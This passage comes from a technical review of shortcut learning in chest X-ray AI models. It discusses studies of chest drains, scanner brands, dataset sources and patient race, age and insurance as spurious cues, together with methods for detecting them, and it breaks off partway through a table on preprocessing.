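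The brand was much easier to identify from the features than the hospital, perhaps because hospitals that own the same brand produce similar images. Some of the networks that recognised the source hospital in earlier tests may have been recognising its machines. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not test whether disease classifiers use this information. ReXGradient-160K covers 79 sites and several brands, so researchers may be able to use it to compare brands within a hospital and hospitals within a brand, if enough sites own more than one brand and the patients are similar enough to match.

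## Experiments that show a model relying on a shortcut

A model's score can fall at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, so to show that a model relies on a particular feature, researchers have to change that feature, or its link with the disease, and keep everything else as constant as possible. They have used four main designs.

| Design | What researchers do | Result that points to a shortcut | Weakness |
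|---|---|---|---|
| Build in a link | Choose training images so that the feature goes with the disease, then test where it does not | The network does worse than one trained without the link | The link may be stronger than any in real data |
| Remove or insert the feature | Edit the images and leave the patients and labels alone | The scores change | The edit may alter other parts of the image |
| Stratify by the feature | Compare results on images with and without it | The model detects disease better when the feature is present | Patients with the feature may have disease that is easier to see |
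| Probe the layers | Attach small classifiers to a network's intermediate layers | The layers respond differently when the feature is present | Information in a layer may not affect the final score |

Zech and colleagues used the first design when they varied how common pneumonia was at each of two training hospitals.

### Training sets skewed by age, sex and other attributes

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, built links between a disease and patients' attributes into the training data. Their main dataset had 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and at least two clinicians had judged from each patient's chart and X-rays whether heart failure or pneumonia was the cause. In one training set, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. They made similar sets for sex, race, obesity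 and pacemakers. They also trained a comparison network on about the same number of patients with no such link. They tested both networks on the same 111 patients, among whom heart failure was not linked to any of the attributes.

Jabbour and colleagues repeated the experiment on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with pneumonia as the disease and 1,000 test patients from each dataset. The table gives the AUROCs for sex.

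| Patients | Disease | Trained with no link to sex | Trained with a perfect link to sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

AUROC also fell when the link was with age, obesity, race, insurance or marital status, although chance could explain the fall for age among the respiratory failure patients. The exception was pacemakers, which are easy to see on an X-ray. Only about 40 patients in the pacemaker training set had heart failure, so the comparison could easily have missed a real fall.

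If every ill patient in the training set is a woman and every healthy one is a man, a network that detects sex fits the labels as well as one that detects disease. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested weaker links between sex and disease in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert images, starting with a set in which all but 50 images were of women with an effusion or men without one. On balanced test images, one of these networks correctly classified only 26% of the images in its worst group, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy in the worst group rose as they raised the share of counterexamples, up to 40% of the training set.

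Choosing patients by sex or age also changes who is in the training set, which could affect the results in other ways. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting an artificial shortcut. They blurred every image very slightly, using one strength of blur for patients with heart failure and another for patients without it. With the pair of blurs easiest to tell apart (filters with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5), the AUROC for heart failure fell from 0.82 to 0.53 on test images where blur and disease had no link. The patients and labels were unchanged, so the blur must have caused the fall. A manufacturer's own smoothing and sharpening could create the same kind of shortcut. The paper's results conflict for the pair hardest to tell apart, where the AUROC fell to 0.62 but the loss was not statistically significant.

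They then tried a simple fix based on transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another. They first trained the network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then on pneumonia in the respiratory failure patients, where pneumonia had no link with the attribute. Finally, they trained only the last layer on the skewed heart failure data. The last layer can weigh existing features differently but cannot create a new detector for, say, age. The table gives the AUROC for heart failure on the 111 test patients.

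| Attribute linked to heart failure | All layers trained on skewed data | Pretrained on public datasets, all layers retrained | Pretrained on public datasets, last layer only | Pretrained on public datasets and pneumonia, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Obesity | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
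| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The fix recovered much of the lost performance but did not remove the shortcut. Heart failure was not linked to sex among the test patients, so a heart failure score that ignored sex would separate women from men with an AUROC of about 0.5. The ordinary network's score separated them with an AUROC of 0.92, and the repaired network's with 0.84. The fix also needs a first task that is not strongly linked to the shortcut. In the blur experiments, most of the benefit disappeared when pneumonia itself was strongly linked to the blur.

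### COVID-19 models and the source of the images

Early COVID-19 datasets linked image source to diagnosis as strongly as the datasets Jabbour and colleagues skewed on purpose, because the images of ill and healthy people often came from different collections. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020) tested how well a network could learn to identify which of four datasets an image came from when most or all of the lungs were blacked out. Such a network can learn little about pneumonia, so its accuracy indicates how well a COVID-19 model could do by recognizing the source alone. The paper recommends that every study using such data report this baseline, although the baseline does not show whether a particular model relies on the shortcut.

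DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they designed one model to represent those in dozens of published studies, then made small changes to it to produce hundreds more, because chance differences in training can produce a wide range of models from the same method. The models performed worse on new datasets. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that, to find out why, they used explanation methods, a category that includes heat maps, and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, reports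 that the models relied on text markers and patient positions specific to each dataset and ignored clinically important signs.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) retrained three published COVID-19 models on COVIDx, the public collection on which Zhang and colleagues later found near-perfect internal scores. On an external test set, the models classified 43%, 35% and 38% of images correctly. Guessing among the three possible answers (COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal) would be right about a third of the time if the classes were equally common. The researchers inspected the images by hand and found disc-shaped markers throughout the COVID-19 images from one of COVIDx's sources. The markers are a plausible shortcut, but the low external scores do not show that the models used them.

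DeGrave and colleagues also concluded that an external test is not enough to show that a model is reliable, according to *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022). For example, very ill patients are more likely to be X-rayed in bed at almost any hospital, so a model that uses position may also score well at a new hospital. It would still fail for someone with early COVID-19 who can stand. Adding images from the new hospital to the training set would not help, because position and illness are linked there too.

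### Chest drains and pneumothorax

Chest drains are a shortcut of the same kind, because many images labelled with pneumothorax show the treatment as well as the disease.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist on the team reviewed the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed one. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a drain and 0.77 for images without.

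The network performs worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, whom it could help most. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas one treated with a drain is usually harmless and already known to the patient's doctors. If the scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, a threshold with a false positive rate of 10% would detect 82% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 41% of those without. The radiologist found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images, so the overall sensitivity would be 74%. A hospital that saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the model misses most untreated cases.

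Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 90% of the network's positive predictions were correct for the group with drains and 60% for the group without. This comparison is less informative than the AUROCs because it depends on the size of each group. If both groups share the same false positives, the second figure would have been only 69% even if the network had been equally sensitive in both.

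Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the test with different training data and different people labelling the drains. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on between 4,000 and 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax. Two data science students with no medical background labelled drains in the CheXpert test images, and Oakden-Rayner supplied the drain labels for ChestX-ray14. The table gives the average AUROC over three training samples.

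| Training images | CheXpert, with drain | CheXpert, without drain | ChestX-ray14, with drain | ChestX-ray14, without drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

More training data improved the results in every column, but the gap between images with and without drains stayed at 0.08 or more at CheXpert's hospital and was larger at the other one. The networks trained on 24,000 images also did better on another hospital's patients with drains (0.811) than on their own hospital's patients without them (0.767). An external test set with many drains would therefore have made the networks appear to work well at a new hospital.

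None of the healthy patients in this test had a drain, so a network that detected only drains would have scored 1.0 in the columns with drains and 0.5 in the others. Hospitals also X-ray patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain, and this test cannot measure how often a model classifies them as ill.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six vision-language models on ChestX-ray14 without training them on its labels. Five detected pneumothorax better when the patients had chest drains, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a version of average precision adjusted for prevalence. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, is weak evidence against the pattern because its AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, no better than guessing.

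The system in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) seems to have avoided the problem. It first outlines the lungs, then classifies the whole region and the small patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. Graf and colleagues report comparable performance with and without chest tubes, and they used the system to find missed cases in a large set of studies. Classifying small patches may help because a patch that shows the edge of the collapsed lung often does not include the tube.

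### Drains, wires and the gap between men and women

In a stratified test, patients with drains may have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. To rule out this explanation, Olesen, Weng and colleagues also examined patients without a pneumothorax in *Slicing Through Bias*. Their ResNet-50 networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in this group too. This held for both sexes in CheXpert, the only one of their two datasets with drain labels for these patients.

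They found the drains again with slice discovery, an automatic search for groups of images on which a model does badly. They first train a small extra layer to compress the features from just before the network's last layer to 128 numbers. They then cluster the images with and without the disease separately, and rank the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Finally, people look at the best and worst clusters to see how they differ. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tried a simpler clustering method, and drains appeared in 17% of the images in their high-error cluster and 84% of those in their low-error cluster.

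Drains may also explain the sex gaps in pneumothorax detection, which run in opposite directions in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The table shows the share of images with a drain in the samples that Olesen and colleagues used.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

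In ChestX-ray14, men with a pneumothorax have drains more often than women do, so a network that relies on drains detects more of the men's cases. In CheXpert, men without a pneumothorax have drains more often than women do, so the same network produces more false alarms for men. These differences would raise the AUROC for men in ChestX-ray14 and lower it in CheXpert, which matches the gaps Weng and colleagues had found. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test set so that the same share of men and women had drains, the AUROC gap between the sexes was no longer significant.

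The explanation matches the observed directions, but drains may not account for the whole gap. Assuming the same normal distributions and the AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.77 from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, these shares would produce a gap of about 0.02 in CheXpert and about 0.01 in ChestX-ray14. The ChestX-ray14 gap would be larger if healthy women there had drains more often than healthy men, but nobody had labelled drains in those images. A gap can also lose significance in a small sample, and the labelled CheXpert sample has only 972 images.

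The same search found another possible shortcut, this time for atelectasis. The researchers checked 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters for electrocardiogram (ECG) wires. Among images without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the worst cluster and 10% of the best. Among images with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst cluster and 99% of the best. So the network tends to predict atelectasis when wires are present. But patients on a heart monitor are often in bed, and their X-rays are mostly AP views, so the network could be using the view or the posture instead. Removing the wires from the images and scoring them again would show whether the network relies on the wires themselves.

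People can recognise a drain or a wire once a cluster draws attention to it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering may miss subtler causes in the image signal, because training pushes a network to discard acquisition differences from the features being clustered. Comparing groups by recorded attributes also misses these causes, since hospitals don't record them.

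### Probing the layers of MedCLIP

Researchers can also look for a shortcut inside the network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each of several intermediate layers and trained it to predict the disease from that layer's features. For a predicted probability $p$, they measure the probe's confidence as

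$$|p - 0.5|$$

which is 0 when the probe is undecided and 0.5 when it is certain. They compared networks trained on clean images with networks trained on images that contained an artificial shortcut. Shortcuts spread over the whole image, such as added noise, raised confidence in the early layers. Shortcuts in one place, such as a coloured square, raised it in the later ones.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to naturally occurring shortcuts. MedCLIP is a vision-language model pretrained on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and two other collections. Pedersen and colleagues left its image network unchanged and trained 17 attached probes on ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumothorax. The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of layers, then rose sharply for ill patients. It also rose more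 for healthy patients with drains than for those without. The researchers interpreted the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in Boland and colleagues' experiments, which had a clean network for comparison. Confidence might rise in the later layers of any network, because those layers combine simple patterns into more specific ones. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a probe that is sure a healthy patient is ill and one that is equally sure the patient is well.

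The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap of 0.028 measures something different from the much larger gap of 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, because Pedersen and colleagues appear to have compared ill patients with drains only to healthy patients with drains. If a drain raises every patient's score by the same amount, it doesn't change the AUROC of that comparison. In the example with normal distributions, both groups would have an AUROC of 0.77 even though a drain raises the score by more than one standard deviation. A small gap within groups is therefore no evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains.

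The researchers also compared the two scanner brands in PadChest. For an enlarged heart, the confidence curves were about the same for both. For pneumothorax, confidence rose in the early layers, as it does with noise spread over the whole image, but the test set had only four pneumothorax images from one of the brands. That brand's images also have an "R" marker in the corner, which would be a localised shortcut, so the researchers could not tell whether the shortcut was localised or spread over the whole image.

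Uncertain drain labels weaken every study in this line of work. The share of ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax images with a drain is 80% according to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 43% to 50% in the sample that Olesen and colleagues used, and 63% in the test set that Pedersen and colleagues used. The samples differ, but there is a way to check the first figure. When two groups of ill patients face the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by the share $w$ of ill patients who have drains:

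$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{drain}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{no drain}}$$

If 80% of the positive cases were in the group with an AUROC of 0.94 and the rest were in the group with 0.77, the overall AUROC would be 0.91. If the share were 63%, it would be 0.88. The reported overall AUROC was 0.87, so the lower share fits better, unless the two groups were compared with different healthy patients.

Drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax are worse, because they come from a network that Sourget and colleagues trained only on images of pneumothorax patients. The network labelled 46% of the ChestX-ray14 test images without a pneumothorax as showing a drain, two to three times the share in CheXpert. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images closely and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also used a network to label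 drains, this time in CheXpert, with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. To limit errors, the researchers kept only the images with the most confident labels. They then linked drains to pneumothorax in the training data by choosing images so that 75% of those with pneumothorax showed a drain, a milder version of Jabbour and colleagues' design.

### Why heat maps can mislead

Heat maps are the most common tool for finding shortcuts. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, weights each feature grid from one of the network's last layers by how strongly it affects the score, adds the weighted grids together and enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray. In a ResNet-50 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the final grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

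A heat map shows where in an image the evidence for a model's prediction is, but not what that evidence is. If the model relies on a marker in the corner, the corner may light up and make the problem obvious. But a blur like the one Jabbour and colleagues added changes every pixel slightly. If the model relies on that blur, the heat map will still highlight some part of the image, perhaps the lungs, which a radiologist would probably find reassuring. A bright patch over the lung could mean fluid, noise or a manufacturer's edge sharpening.

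People also tend to look at only a few heat maps. Janizek told HospiMedica (*Medical AI Models Rely on 'Shortcuts' That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*) that a COVID-19 model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many.

Achara and colleagues' method, called OSCAR, replaces this inspection with a statistical test over the whole test set. It needs three networks: the one under audit, one trained to recognise the suspected attribute (here, sex), and a reference network trained for the same disease on balanced data. For each network, they divide every heat map into small blocks, rank the blocks by importance, and take each block's median rank over all images. They then measure how closely the audited network's ranking follows the sex network's ranking, after removing what both share with the reference. If $r$ is the correlation between two rankings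 and $a$, $s$ and $b$ stand for the audited, sex and balanced networks, the result is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{as} - r_{ab}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ab}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{ab}$ is 0.8 and $r_{sb}$ is 0.5. If $r_{as}$ is 0.4, the result is 0, because the overlap with the sex network is no more than expected from the reference. If $r_{as}$ is 0.7, the result is 0.58.

For the effusion networks trained on heavily skewed CheXpert images, the result was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and the size of the blocks. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added counterexamples, so it tracked the strength of a shortcut they had built in. The blocks responsible were spread over much of the chest, which may mean that the sex cue is diffuse. In that case the method can detect the shortcut but not locate it. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because they come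 from shuffling the blocks as if each were independent, while neighbouring blocks often share one cell of the original grid.

One map for a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that appears in only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) computes a map for each image and then groups images with similar patterns. Each of the five datasets tested, including CheXpert, contained several patterns with different error rates, so an auditor could start with the images the model is most likely to get wrong. Hiding the regions that the maps linked to the disease made the models much less accurate, which shows that those regions did affect the score. Both methods require the auditor to name the suspected attribute in advance and have labels for it, so neither would have found the chest drains in ChestX-ray14 before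 a radiologist noticed them while looking at the errors.

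## Models that recognise race, age or insurance, and whether they use it

Radiologists generally cannot recognise a patient's race on a chest X-ray, but neural networks can, with few errors. A network that recognises a patient's group could lower its disease scores for groups in which the disease is less common, which would produce the shifted scores and unequal error rates described earlier. But a network can encode an attribute in its features without using it to predict disease.

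### Recognising race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University, where 47% of the patients are Black. The table gives the AUROC for recognising Black patients.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
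|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

Race recognition transfers between these hospitals with little loss, so it cannot depend mainly on anything specific to one hospital. Yang and colleagues also asked three experienced radiologists to judge sex, age and race on 480 MIMIC-CXR images, and a simple classifier using CheXzero's features did better.

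To find an explanation, Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether other information about the patients could predict race, and whether networks still recognised race when the images lacked an obvious clue.

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only, CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together, Emory | 0.64–0.65 |
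| Images labelled "No Finding", MIMIC-CXR, Black patients | 0.95 |
| Images without the brightest pixels, mostly bone, MIMIC-CXR, Black patients | 0.96 |
| Images with added noise, MIMIC-CXR | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred images, MIMIC-CXR | 0.64–0.72 |

Networks usually recognised race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole image. They also recognised it in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

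These tests are good evidence against any single recorded characteristic as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a mixture of unrecorded ones. Body mass index, for example, does not describe where a person carries muscle and fat. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. They also assume that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients the same way regardless of race, which later work questioned.

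### How the hospital took the image

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues trained classifiers using only the number of pixels at each grey level from 1 to 255 in each image. They used 298,827 images from three American centres and MIMIC-CXR. Their best reported AUROC was 0.77, for separating Black patients from everyone else.

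That figure is probably too high. It comes with an accuracy of 68.5%, while a neural network on the same data had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUROC of 0.684, so the figure and its accuracy may have been swapped. The pooled data also mix hospitals with very different shares of Black patients, so a classifier could score higher by recognising the hospital. On the individual datasets, the best tree-based classifiers had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. Grey levels carry some information about race, but much less than the full image.

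Burns and colleagues also trained networks on full images from a single model of machine, with the tube voltage and exposure held constant. The AUROC for race was still about 0.99. Networks can therefore recognise race without differences in machine model, tube voltage or exposure, although they may still use these differences where they exist.

Lotter (2024) studied such differences in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite this work in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* as evidence that technical factors such as the view contribute heavily to race recognition. Lotfinia and colleagues note that Lotter also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between race groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

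A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose that, at one shared threshold, a model wrongly clears 30% of ill patients on PA images and 10% on AP images, whatever their race. If 60% of ill Black patients' images and 40% of ill White patients' images are PA, the underdiagnosis rates are

$$0.6\times 30\% + 0.4\times 10\% = 22\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\times 30\% + 0.6\times 10\% = 18\%$$

The model treats the two groups identically within each view, but their overall underdiagnosis rates still differ by four percentage points. Setting each view's threshold to give a 20% underdiagnosis rate removes the gap without the hospital needing to know anyone's race.

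X-ray view is unlikely to explain all of the race gaps, because most of them remained when Lotfinia and colleagues held it constant. But their models detected individual findings, so the result does not directly measure how much of the "No Finding" gap would remain with Lotter's method.

### Predicting insurance from normal X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues predicted patients' insurance type from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70, although insurance has no direct effect on the lungs. Their heat maps highlighted bone edges and joints, and they suspected the network was really estimating age, since most Americans aged 65 or over have Medicare.

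In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025), Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation. They kept only frontal images of patients under 65 with the "No Finding" label and no support devices, which left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert. They then trained three kinds of network to distinguish private from public insurance (Medicare or Medicaid).

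| Data | DenseNet-121 | Swin transformer | MedMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.701 | 0.618 | 0.668 |
| CheXpert | 0.683 | 0.606 | 0.618 |
| MIMIC-CXR, insurance labels assigned at random | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.506 |
| MIMIC-CXR, White patients only | 0.695 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| CheXpert, White patients only | 0.654 | 0.585 | 0.581 |

The signal is modest but real. Restricting the MIMIC-CXR data to White patients barely changed it, so race cannot be its main source. Blacking out any one of nine regions of the image also made little difference.

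Demographics probably explain a good part of the signal, though not all of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that age, sex and race do not explain it, because the best classifier using only those three had an AUROC of 0.59. But 0.59 is almost halfway from guessing (0.50) to 0.70. They also gave this classifier age in three broad bands, while a network may estimate age more finely from the image.

They suggest that the rest may come from the effects of stress, nutrition and access to care on the body, but the evidence for this is thin. They reason that differences between hospitals cannot be the whole cause because MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital, gave the strongest result. But one hospital still has several wards and machines, and the study did not hold the X-ray view constant. People under 65 usually qualify for Medicare through long-term disability or kidney failure, so the publicly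 insured group may include more people who are too ill to stand for an X-ray.

Chen and colleagues assume that a network could easily learn a link between insurance and disease, but they did not test whether disease models use insurance.

### Why encoding is not enough

To test whether a network trained to detect disease also encodes race, researchers usually freeze all its layers except the last, replace the last with a new one, and train only that layer to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues used this test to argue that disease models risk using race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applies it to age, race and sex in several kinds of medical image and finds all three encoded.

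Glocker and colleagues ran the test on CheXpert with four networks, two of which had never been trained on X-rays, and showed why a positive result is hard to interpret.

| Network before the new last layer | AUROC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.78 |
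| Random weights | 0.67 |

A network trained on photographs of dogs and cars cannot have learned to use race to diagnose disease, but its features are general enough for a new last layer to predict race from them.

The last layer of a disease model computes a score $s = w^\top f + b$ from the features $f$, using weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Suppose that the average features of healthy Black patients and healthy White patients differ by $d$. Their average scores then differ by

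$$\Delta s = w^\top d$$

This is zero if $d$ is at right angles to $w$, even when another classifier could recognise race perfectly from $d$. It therefore depends on whether the direction that separates the groups overlaps with the one that separates ill from healthy patients.

Glocker and colleagues looked for this overlap by plotting the directions along which the features varied most. In the disease model, the main direction separated ill from healthy patients. They saw no obvious pattern by race or sex, but age did line up with disease. When they trained a multitask model to predict disease, sex and race, sex and race appeared clearly in the features, but mostly in different directions from disease.

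They found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak links. Some of their statistical tests did find that scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black and White patients, even in test data resampled to give the groups similar ages and prevalence.

The multitask model's error rates point the same way. The table compares it with the ordinary disease model on MIMIC-CXR.

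| Label | Rate | White, ordinary | White, multitask | Black, ordinary | Black, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Sensitivity | 84% | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| Pleural effusion | FPR | 22% | 23% | 15% | 11% |
| No Finding | Sensitivity | 75% | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| No Finding | FPR | 19% | 18% | 25% | 27% |

Teaching the network to recognise race widened every gap. The sensitivity gap for effusion grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, although the AUROC in each group was unchanged. On CheXpert, however, where the prevalence of effusion differs less between the groups, the race gaps hardly changed. A network that scored patients partly by their group's prevalence would produce this pattern, but the evidence is a single comparison on each dataset.

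### Removing an attribute from the features

A more direct test is to remove the attribute from the features and see how disease detection changes. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports this test for 24 attributes, using six foundation models that had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers subtracted the part of each feature that a linear model could predict from the attribute, then retrained the disease classifier.

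| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it | Average fall in AUROC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's link with the finding explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers depended on that attribute. How easily the attribute could be predicted from the features was a poor guide to this dependence. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between the sexes or age groups.

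The small fall for race does not show that the classifiers ignored it, because AUROC is a poor measure of this kind of use. Suppose 20% of images come from Black patients, effusion has the MIMIC-CXR prevalences of 16% in Black and 27% in White patients, and a model has an AUROC of 0.90 within each group, with the normal score distributions used earlier. The model's overall AUROC is 0.900 if it ignores race and 0.902 if it adjusts every score correctly for the group's prevalence.

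However, at a threshold that gives White patients a false positive rate of 20%, the adjusted model has a sensitivity of 83% in White patients and 73% in Black patients, whose false positive rate is 11%. The multitask model's figures are close to these. Even if a model relied on race as fully as the prevalences justify, removing race would lower its AUROC by only 0.002.

The method also removes only what a linear model can find. A small neural network could still recognise race from the remaining features, with an AUROC of 0.91.

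### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checked whether the fairness gap changed with it. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, so using medically useful information about age, for example, is not necessarily a shortcut.

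One study trained networks on ChestX-ray14 to detect effusion, with a second output that predicted age. During training, a multiplier set how strongly the age output influenced the shared layers. Positive values pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and negative values pushed it to discard age. The study trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 multiplier values.

They measured how strongly each network encoded age by freezing it and predicting age from its features. The average error was 11.9 years for ordinary networks, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the mean age. They measured unfairness by how quickly sensitivity and the false positive rate changed with age, then calculated the rank correlation between age error and unfairness. If networks use age as a shortcut, those with larger age errors should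 be fairer, giving a negative correlation.

| Training data | Difference in mean age, ill and healthy patients | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had built in and found none in the balanced data. It also gave the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from using it. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the odds of a positive call changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

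Brown and colleagues then tested race, using networks that detected an enlarged heart in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps between Black and White patients (rank correlation 0.469). Some networks had smaller gaps than the ordinary model and were just as accurate. This is better evidence that a disease model used race than any of the tests on frozen features, because the researchers changed how strongly the networks encoded race.

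This is still a single finding from one hospital. All the networks were tested on the same 3,818 patients, so anything unusual about them could affect every network's results. Only about 300 of those patients were Black, if the proportion matches the rest of CheXpert. The method detects whether a link exists but does not measure its size.

Similar correlations can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses a shortcut. In the data for a skin disease model, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The model encoded age strongly, and its error rates differed greatly by age. The rank correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause of the differences. They do identify a shortcut for effusion, where the correlation was −0.224.

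### Whether preprocessing hides race

Race is recognisable from many parts of an X-ray, so researchers have tried limiting what the network receives. Sutariya and Petersen trained DenseNet-121 models to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, using one image per patient, and tested them on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One set of models received images in which everything except the lungs and a margin around them was blacked out. Another received images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and a third received images processed with CLAHE, which equalises contrast separately in small tiles.

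| Preparation | Race AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUROC, CheXpert | Disease AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | Disease AUROC, CheXpert | Race gap in disease AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
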